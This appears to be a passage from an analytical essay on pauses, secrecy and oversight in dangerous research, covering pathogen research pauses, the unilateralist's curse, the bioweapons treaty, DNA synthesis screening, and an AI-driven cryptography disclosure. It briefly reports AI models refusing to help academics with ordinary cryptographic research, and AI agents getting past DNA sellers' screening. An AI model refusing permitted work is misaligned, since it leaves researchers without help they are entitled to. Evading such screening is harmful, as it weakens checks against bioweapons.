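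The omission of weapons from the discussion at Asilomar looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union was starting a secret programme at about the same time to use genetic engineering in biological weapons. Laboratory containment does not protect against a government that wants to release something. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped a programme that already violated a treaty, but it might have led funders to think about misuse sooner. The Fink committee did not publish its list of seven worrying kinds of experiment until 2004.

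There is also some evidence that the public could have taken part. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held up some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study it. After several months the panel recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This was much the same conclusion the scientists had reached, and the delay was no longer than the one they had imposed on themselves.

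The two readings are mostly compatible. The narrow agenda probably made it easier to agree on containment in a few days, and containment was a good way to address the danger of accidents. The field's growth shows that this restraint did not seriously hold it back, but it is not evidence that the restraint was necessary or that the subjects left off the agenda were unimportant.

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, which preceded the statement against creating mirror life. This time the programme included biological weapons, along with artificial intelligence and organisms designed for use outside the laboratory. This went a long way towards addressing the critics' concerns about misuse, but the meeting did less to address those about public participation, since the organisers still chose who attended.

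NIH began its own reassessment in September 2025. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy to replace the guidelines that followed Asilomar. NIH wrote the draft after six regional listening sessions and other consultations with researchers, biosafety professionals and the public. The old guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would also cover natural microbes that cause human disease, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. So NIH still wants to match precautions to danger, but no longer thinks the use of one technique is a good way to decide which research needs oversight.

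### The flu researchers' pause

Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in January 2012, at the height of the argument over the ferret experiments. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), they agreed not to try to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, or to experiment with the live viruses they had already shown could spread among ferrets. The pause did not cover publication, so both disputed papers came out in full while it was in force.

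The researchers wanted time "to find the best solutions" but did not say what would count as a solution. They extended the pause by almost eight months, and then three leading flu researchers called for work to resume, saying that some countries had met the conditions and others were close. In January 2013 the 39 original signatories and one new one declared the pause over. So the people who wanted to do the research decided when it was safe enough to restart. They did ask colleagues in countries that had not yet set their own conditions, including the United States, to keep waiting.

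The US set its conditions a month later, in February 2013, when NIH issued a framework with seven criteria that certain H5N1 experiments had to meet to get funding. NIH had discussed a draft with flu researchers from several countries the previous December. For example, there had to be no feasible safer way to answer the same question, and someone in the health department above the funding agency had to review the project.

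Another criterion, which Epstein considers the most important and calls the "No Blue Sky" principle, required that the virus could also arise through natural evolution. If a virus would never appear in nature, learning how to fight it has little benefit, and the only likely source of an outbreak is the laboratory that made it. This sensible rule can exclude some of the worst experiments without any estimate of accident rates. Epstein notes that the 2024 policy left it out.

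The flu pause delayed a small field's work on one question by about a year. Nobody seems to have measured how that delay affected pandemic preparedness, or shown that laboratories were safer when the pause ended. The pause's scope also soon became outdated. Within months of the pause ending, another bird flu, H7N9, was killing people in China, and in August 2013 the health department had to extend the H5N1 framework to cover it.

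### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The next pause followed accidents at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2014 the agencies reported that staff had shipped live anthrax they believed was inactivated, contaminated a mild bird flu with H5N1, and found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. None of these accidents involved altered pandemic viruses, as Epstein points out, but they showed that skilled people in well-equipped laboratories make mistakes. Similar mistakes with an altered pandemic virus could be far worse.

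Scientists disagreed about what to do. The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, answered that such research could be done safely, and that its benefits and risks were hard to assess accurately because its results were often unexpected.

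On 17 October 2014 the White House paused new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It also asked researchers with existing grants to stop such work voluntarily. The pause applied to every federal agency, so another department could not fund a project that the health department had to turn down. An agency head could make an exception only for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", which excluded important work that could wait for the new policy.

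NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered, according to the Congressional Research Service. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that it had initially stopped 21 projects and that NIH had made exceptions for ten, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers needed a virus that would make mice ill so that they could test drugs and vaccines. The wording of the pause covered this work because mice are mammals, although a virus adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people.

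The government had promised to lift the pause when it adopted a new policy. It held two public symposia, commissioned Gryphon's risk assessment and asked the biosecurity board for advice, which arrived in May 2016. Officials then took another 19 months to turn that advice into a working review system. Half of the 38-month pause therefore came after the studies had finished, and much of that half had no value as time to learn more before deciding.

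The hardest dispute about the pause is whether it should have covered research that went ahead at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. With support from an NIH grant first awarded in 2014, scientists there made altered bat coronaviruses and found that they could infect human cells. Those who say the pause should not have covered this work, including NIH, argue that the unaltered virus could already infect human cells, so the scientists had not made it more transmissible. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which obtained internal emails, reports that NIH managers flagged further experiments proposed under the grant and sent them to a committee of the agency's own scientists, which let them go ahead.

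This case shows how much a pause depends on who interprets its wording. The agency that had chosen to fund the project also decided whether the pause applied to it. The case does not show that the research caused COVID-19. NIH has said that the viruses in the published experiments were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it, and the pandemic's origin is still disputed.

### The suspensions since May 2025

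The executive order of 5 May 2025 also required agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research until the White House issued a new policy. Two days later, NIH asked its grantees to look for such research in their laboratories and work out how to halt it safely. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), a further notice issued on 18 June, records that request and covers the termination or suspension of existing projects.

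In July NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. It also reported that NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension in a letter. According to 虎嗅网, some of the suspended projects studied antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses and didn't use pathogens directly.

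Tuberculosis kills more people than any other single infectious agent, about 1.3 million in the year before the suspensions. But it spreads slowly and antibiotics can usually cure it, so specialists do not generally expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. NIH had flagged 12 of the 22 projects because they might make the bacterium resistant to drugs or harder to detect. The fact that tuberculosis is treatable is a weaker defence of these projects, since resistance could make it less so. Treatment Action Group argues more convincingly that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to study how the bacterium resists drugs that it already resists in patients. ASM (2025), written for 40 organisations, adds that the stopped work included experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years.

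NIH staff had apparently made a similar judgement. Treatment Action Group, citing The Washington Post, says that Memoli overruled agency experts and added to the list nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that they considered safe. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that the institute's staff had been asked to identify every project that might fall under the definition, but had "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding for themselves which ones did. Memoli ordered a temporary pause for the full list, with final decisions to follow under the new policy.

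Pausing all doubtful research and sorting it afterwards is reasonable if the sorting is quick, but the policy needed for the sorting came more than ten months late. In *A possible turning point for research governance in the life sciences*, Gillum (2025) had warned early on that the order's vague definitions and abrupt deadline left laboratories in a policy vacuum.

People who wanted stricter control were also unhappy with the list. *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025) reports that it contained almost no work on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a prominent critic of gain-of-function research, said that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition and should have stopped. He accused the NIH staff responsible for virology of deliberately not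 reporting them, though the staff may have read the definition differently. If Ebright is right that the projects met the definition, NIH stopped research on a slow, treatable disease but let the kind of work that had prompted the policy continue.

### The four pauses compared

| | Recombinant DNA | Flu researchers' pause | US funding pause | US suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who called it | Eleven scientists | 39 flu researchers | The White House | The White House |
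| What it covered | Two kinds of experiment | Making H5N1 spread more easily among mammals | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Work with any agent or toxin that might have one of seven outcomes |
| How long it lasted | About 7 months | 12 months (60 days planned) | 38 months | 19 months so far (about 4 planned) |
| What ended it | Agreement on graded containment | A declaration by the researchers | A new review system | Nothing yet |
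| Research affected | Short delays | About a year of work on one question | 21 projects, 10 later exempted | About 40 projects at first, roughly half on tuberculosis |
| Was risk shown to fall? | No, but later tests found less danger than feared | No | No | No |

The current suspensions have probably already cost more research time than the funding pause did. Eleven projects stopped for 38 months comes to about 35 years of project time. Forty projects stopped from mid-July 2025 to early December 2026 comes to

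40 × 16.5 ÷ 12 = 55 years.

This comparison is rough because projects differ in size. It also leaves out the time the ten exempted projects lost and the additional projects NIH has suspended since July 2025. Nobody has published an account of which findings or treatments these delays held up.

### Why quiet years prove so little

No pandemic is known to have come from the research that these pauses covered. That is almost exactly what one would expect if the pauses had made no difference. Suppose each of the 11 projects stopped until 2017 carried the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated for a laboratory, a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per year of starting a pandemic. Over 35 project-years, the chance that the pause prevented one was between

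35 × 0.01% = 0.35%

and

35 × 0.1% = 3.5%.

Even at the higher figure, there was a 96.5 percent chance that no pandemic would have happened without the pause. Preventing a 3.5 percent chance of a pandemic would be a great achievement, but the record would look the same if Fouchier's much lower estimate was right and the pause prevented practically nothing.

Counting laboratory infections instead of pandemics would not help much, because infections are also rare. At the rate Lipsitch and Inglesby used, about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year, 35 years of work would produce an average of 0.07 infections. Spills, torn gloves and failed equipment are common enough to count, so a funder could compare their frequency before and after a pause. No one appears to have done this for any of the four pauses.

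A pause also postpones some risk without removing it. When funding resumed in December 2017, researchers could apply to do the same experiments. The total danger falls only if the work resumes with better precautions, or if people decide during the pause that some of it isn't worth doing. The 2013 criteria and the 2017 review system might have reduced the danger, but Britschgi reports that the health department's panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all proceed unchanged. That could mean that few dangerous projects existed, that researchers avoided proposing them, or that NIH did not send them to the panel.

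The record is more informative about how to design a pause. Berg's group and the flu researchers described which experiments should stop, so other scientists could tell fairly easily whether theirs were included. The two government pauses covered any project that officials thought might have a certain outcome, and officials disagreed with scientists, and sometimes with one another, about which projects qualified. A narrow description can miss a related danger, as the flu pause would have missed H7N9, but it is easier to fix than a vague one because adding a named virus takes only a sentence.

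Exemptions matter most when a pause covers a broad range of research. NIH let nearly half of the projects stopped in 2014 continue, which suggests either that the original wording was too broad or that exemptions were too easy to get. Because of these exemptions, researchers developing treatments for MERS did not have to wait three years. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, NIH said that all 40 projects it had suspended the year before were still paused.

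The pauses that ended did so when people agreed on rules, adopted a policy or declared that enough time had passed. None ended because someone had shown that the research had become safer. Such conditions are easy to check, but they make the length of a pause depend on how quickly a committee or government office works. They can also change during a pause. Under the 2025 order, the suspension was to last until there was a new policy. NIH has since added conditions requiring guidance and a review body, both of which are still missing, so the tuberculosis projects remain suspended without a final decision on whether they were ever dangerous gain-of-function research.

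## Can restraint work when others may do or publish the research?

The pauses of 1974 and 2012 held because nearly everyone who could do the experiments agreed to stop. Such agreement is harder to reach when dozens of groups can do the same work, or when some of them answer to rival governments. Even if the others hold back, one group may do the research or publish it.

### The most optimistic group decides

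Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that when any one group can act alone on its own judgement, harmful things happen more often than they should, even if every group cares only about the common good. In one imaginary example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them want to keep it secret, but one thinks publication would help defenders and mentions it at a conference.

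Suppose 20 independent groups consider an experiment that would do more harm than good, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

With five groups it would be 23 percent, and with 100 groups more than 99 percent.

The group that acts is usually the one that has most overestimated the experiment's value. Suppose the true value is −100 units, and the groups' estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 61 units. Each group then has about a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking the value is positive. With 20 groups, the highest estimate averages about +14. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

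Real groups read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be below 64 percent. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the figure would be 5 percent, but then asking other groups for their opinion would not help.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests when any one of several groups could go ahead. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot, each group can suppose that it is the only one in favour and ask why, since 19 other competent groups that left an experiment alone may have seen a reason not to do it. A group can also defer to a majority or an official body, even if it still thinks its own view is right.

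Requiring even limited agreement between groups reduces the risk a lot. In the example, there is only an 8 percent chance that at least three of the 20 groups wrongly favour the experiment, so a rule that nobody goes ahead without the support of two other groups would cut the risk from 64 to 8 percent. But to consult others, a group has to describe a dangerous idea to them.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not apply to everyone who can act alone, because people who know they may be wrong will be more cautious. That is true in principle, but they would have to be very cautious. To bring the overall chance of a wrong decision back to 5 percent, each of the 20 groups would have to reduce its own chance to about 0.26 percent. Scientists who could lose credit for a discovery by hesitating are unlikely to manage this.

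Deference can also suppress worthwhile research. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed. If each of 20 groups can veto a valuable experiment and has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will block it.

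Scientists should defer more to their colleagues when a mistake would be harder to undo. Other scientists can correct a wrong theory, even if its author published it over their objections. The EA Forum's example of the unilateralist's curse is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which nobody has managed to reverse. It seems reasonable to let scientists defy their colleagues unless the result could spread by itself or help someone start a pandemic.

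### A treaty without inspectors

All of these remedies depend on goodwill, which rival governments may lack, as the history of the Biological Weapons Convention shows. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officials presented as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could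 not prove it. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme in detail, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

The convention had no inspectors and did not require members to declare their laboratories. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Members later agreed to exchange information about their facilities each year, but many never sent any. From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a system of declarations and visits. The United States then rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

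The American objection had some merit. Much of the equipment in a vaccine factory could also produce a weapon, so an inspector has to work out what the owners intend. Chemical weapons have had an international inspectorate since 1997, but a military stockpile of nerve agent is much easier to recognise than a biological weapons programme, which can begin with a few vials. Still, routine visits would have made it harder to hide a programme the size of Biopreparat.

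The convention probably discouraged some governments from starting programmes, and it forced the Soviet Union to keep its programme secret. However, the Soviet Union expanded that programme even though the United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and stopped its own. Mistrust made this worse. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said after moving to the United States that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too.

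A treaty on dangerous research would face the same difficulty unless inspectors had something to look for. The draft treaty on superintelligence therefore relies on counting specialised chips. But a biology laboratory working secretly on a mirror cell might look much like any other.

### Controlling what everyone has to buy

Research is easier to check when it depends on something only a few suppliers sell. Many biologists order custom-made DNA instead of making it themselves. A seller can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and have an expert look at anything suspicious. This is called synthesis screening. It applies equally to universities, companies and foreign customers, and sellers don't have to know about every laboratory.

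Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. The group has put its share of the world market at about 80 percent, but an attacker can buy from the other 20 percent. This is another version of the unilateralist's curse, because the least careful seller determines whether a dangerous order is filled.

Suppose there were 20 sellers, and each screened its orders and caught 95 percent of the dangerous ones. An attacker who tried them all would have a 64 percent chance of getting an order past at least one, if their mistakes were independent. If the first seller to refuse an order warned the others and the police, the attacker's chance would fall to about 5 percent. Sharing warnings would therefore help more than a moderate improvement in each seller's accuracy.

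Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. In 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from sellers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, US sellers had no general legal duty to screen. The European Commission had proposed one in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states still had to approve it.

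Screening should be in a better position, given that it is one of the cheaper safeguards available. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that compulsory screening and better protected AI models would together remove most of the added risk from AI. Screening will become less effective if nobody updates it, because AI agents are already good at getting past sellers' checks and laboratories can now buy machines that make DNA on the premises. Supply could also be controlled through the makers of those machines, but only until many laboratories own one.

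### Where a funding ban stops

The US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research is enforced through federal funding. A company that takes no federal money has no grant to lose, so the ban may miss much of the pathogen research that private organisations do. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that earlier US rules on biosafety and dual-use research had the same limit, because they applied only to institutions that accepted government grants.

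The ban can reach laboratories abroad that want American funding. It would have covered Fouchier's bird flu experiments in Rotterdam, because NIH paid for them. It would not have stopped the Canadian scientists who made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, because a private company funded their work. When they announced it in 2017, critics said the work provided a roadmap for making smallpox. At least two journals rejected the paper before a third published it in 2018.

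A funding ban can still do a lot of good, because much pathogen research depends on public money and few companies could profit from a dangerous virus. But if a government thinks an experiment could kill millions of people, there seems to be little reason to let privately funded scientists do it. Bloomfield and colleagues want biosecurity rules to cover all scientists, whoever funds them.

### Whether to withhold what somebody has found

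The discoverers of a dangerous result and a journal usually decide whether to publish it. In 2005 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) considered a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, and unanimously supported publication. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would "have published the paper even if the NSABB had voted otherwise".

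He was within his rights. In 2016 the board acknowledged that the US government could not order cuts to a paper it did not own or control. A presidential directive also keeps most basic research unclassified. Some other governments have more power. The Netherlands, for example, made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could publish his bird flu paper in an American journal.

*Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) argues that governments should sometimes be able to censor dual-use research. Scientists often lack the secret intelligence needed to judge how likely misuse is, and their careers depend on publishing. If a laboratory found an easy way to make something as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox, there would be no good reason to let its staff decide whether to publish.

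Officials have biases too. A regulator has an incentive to censor too much, because people will blame it for a disaster it failed to prevent but won't credit it with a discovery it allowed. Researchers who cannot predict its decisions may avoid harmless topics. Repressive governments also routinely claim that the speech they suppress is dangerous. Evans and colleagues therefore reject a simple comparison of costs and benefits and borrow three ideas from the law and philosophy of free speech.

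One proposed safeguard is to make the body that decides on censorship independent of politicians and of the agency that funds the research. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity lacked this independence, because NIH both coordinated it and funded the kind of work it reviewed. In 2014 NIH dismissed the board's original members as concern about gain-of-function research was growing.

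Evans and colleagues also want a version of "strict scrutiny", the test American courts apply when a government restricts speech because of its content. A restriction on research would have to serve a compelling purpose such as preventing a pandemic, cover no more than that purpose requires, and be the least restrictive method available. A regulator could refuse funding for weaker reasons than it would need to suppress a finding.

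The third idea limits what can count as a danger. In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that a government may ban instructions for making bombs at home but not speech that advocates revolution, even if both lead to violence. People can accept the first ban and still decide for themselves what to believe. Instructions for making a pandemic pathogen are like instructions for making a bomb. In 2003, officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency tried to suppress data on climate change that threatened a political position. Under Scanlon's argument, that threat would not justify suppressing the data.

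Scanlon's distinction is convincing, and it would stop the worst abuses. It is less useful for papers that combine evidence with instructions, as the bird flu papers did. People on both sides of that dispute agreed that a pandemic would be terrible but disagreed about how much the details would help an attacker or a defender. Strict scrutiny handles such papers better, because it would require officials to remove only the dangerous details and share them with people who need them.

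Evans and colleagues treat the withholding of the supposed new botulinum toxin's sequence as close to a limited restriction of this kind, because the researchers withheld it only until someone found an antitoxin. But the case showed that a time limit is a good idea only if enough people can work on the remedy in the meantime.

Sceptics also doubt that censorship can work. A determined scientist can post a paper online, a foreign competitor may publish first, and private laboratories may never submit their work to anyone. Evans and colleagues reply that even imperfect secrecy is worth having if the alternative might be billions of deaths. They add that classified research has often been productive. Governments could also confine the most dangerous experiments to a few laboratories. In 2014 Richard Ebright recommended cutting the number of high-containment laboratories in the United States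 from about 1,500 to between 25 and 50.

How much time secrecy buys depends on how many others are close to the same result. Suppose five other groups each have a 10 percent chance per year of finding it. The chance that none of them has done so after two years is

0.9¹⁰ = 0.35.

If only one other group is close, the chance is 81 percent. Two years of secrecy may be enough to develop a drug or fix software. If no remedy is possible, secrecy still delays the danger, but the case for it then depends on keeping the secret for a very long time.

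### Letting some people see the data

A middle option between publication and secrecy is to share research only with people who need it. The US government hoped to do this with the missing bird flu details in 2011, but the board reported in 2016 that nobody had yet found a workable way to restrict unclassified information like this. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a way to restrict data that could train AI models to design dangerous viruses. More than 100 researchers at the 2025 Asilomar meeting had already endorsed controls on such data.

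Their system has five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs.

| Level | What the data could teach an AI model | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything else in biology, which is nearly all of it | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Which species a virus can infect, and similar traits, in families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
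| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their software to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use such systems to study patients' records without taking copies.

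There is some evidence that withholding training data limits what models can do. Two biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did worse on tasks involving certain viruses when developers left data on those viruses out of training. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their data levels assume detailed measurements of what viruses do are more dangerous than genetic sequences alone. If models can learn the same things from sequences, which are much more widely available, the levels would need revision.

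An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The rules would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. They would also exempt data on any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, when fast sharing saves lives. The outbreak exception is sensible, though it would release some data just when many people are paying attention to the pathogen.

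The secure computers matter because everyone who has a copy of the data can leak it. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing or releasing the data. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 5 percent with 50 users and 63 percent with 1,000. If users can never take the data away, a system can admit many more of them for the same risk. But small laboratories could not afford this kind of computing without public money.

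### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These flaws are mathematical, so ordinary software repairs will not remove them. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist quantum computers, did not have these weaknesses.

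The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, urged the owners of the most sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum methods immediately. It mentioned discoveries by AI companies, which it did not name. At least one other firm knew more than the public. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the head of the internet company Cloudflare said the company had received a briefing.

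The secret may be much older than the statement. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies and the government had been talking since the summer, and that the government had asked for a pause in this research. It was unclear whether every company had complied. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause.

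Outsiders began working out the missing details within hours of the NSA's advice. The recommendation to switch to post-quantum methods was already a clue, because these replace only certain kinds of cryptography, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, then examined the list of algorithms the NSA told operators to look for. The list included the 256-bit elliptic curves that much of the internet uses, but the agency still accepted RSA and a larger curve as temporary measures. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", probably because of a method that works on ordinary computers.

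Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's earlier guidance had already preferred RSA and the larger curve, so the list might have looked much the same without any discovery. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that the smaller curves are broken. You would expect a list like this 90 percent of the time if they are, and 60 percent of the time if they are not. Having seen it, you should raise your estimate only to

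(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The figures are invented, but they show why two experts can reasonably disagree about the same document. Soghoian reports that the security specialist Bruce Schneier later heard from a source that one of the 256-bit curves was broken.

Whoever is right about the curves, every capable rival learned from the announcement that a weakness exists and that AI can find it. Short of the method itself, that may be the most useful thing an attacker could learn, because it shows that the search is worth paying for. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing this, since people will not replace the cryptography in millions of systems without a convincing reason, and any such reason will also interest an attacker.

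The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Suppose three other teams could find the weaknesses, and each has a 3 percent chance per month of doing so. Over the seven months to the end of June, the chance that none of them succeeds is

0.97²¹ = 0.53.

Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months of each other, which suggests that others may soon find them too. Publishing the method would still be reckless while most systems are exposed. Withholding it seems right for now, even if it stays secret for only a few months.

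Vague warnings have done harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of apparently conflicting messages in which cryptocurrencies plunged and even security experts could not tell how serious the threat was. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the change and break important systems. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) argues that it is sometimes more responsible to wait before communicating. Waiting would have avoided some of the confusion, but defenders would have started later.

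Limiting what people publish is also different from limiting what they study. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks and adversaries will keep looking for weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest hold the same view. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that AI models have begun refusing to help academics with ordinary cryptographic research. If that continues, AI companies and the NSA will have the best tools for finding weaknesses, and independent researchers won't.

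The NSA has the kind of conflict of interest that Evans and colleagues wanted to avoid, because an agency that breaks codes has a reason to keep a weakness secret for longer than defenders need. Nobody outside the government knows whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses. Soghoian notes that the official process for deciding when to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. An independent panel with access to the findings could judge when secrecy had stopped helping defenders.

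Such a panel could not make publication safe just by waiting until everyone had switched to new cryptography. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. New cryptography will not protect those copies, so publishing the method could expose old secrets even years after the last system has changed.
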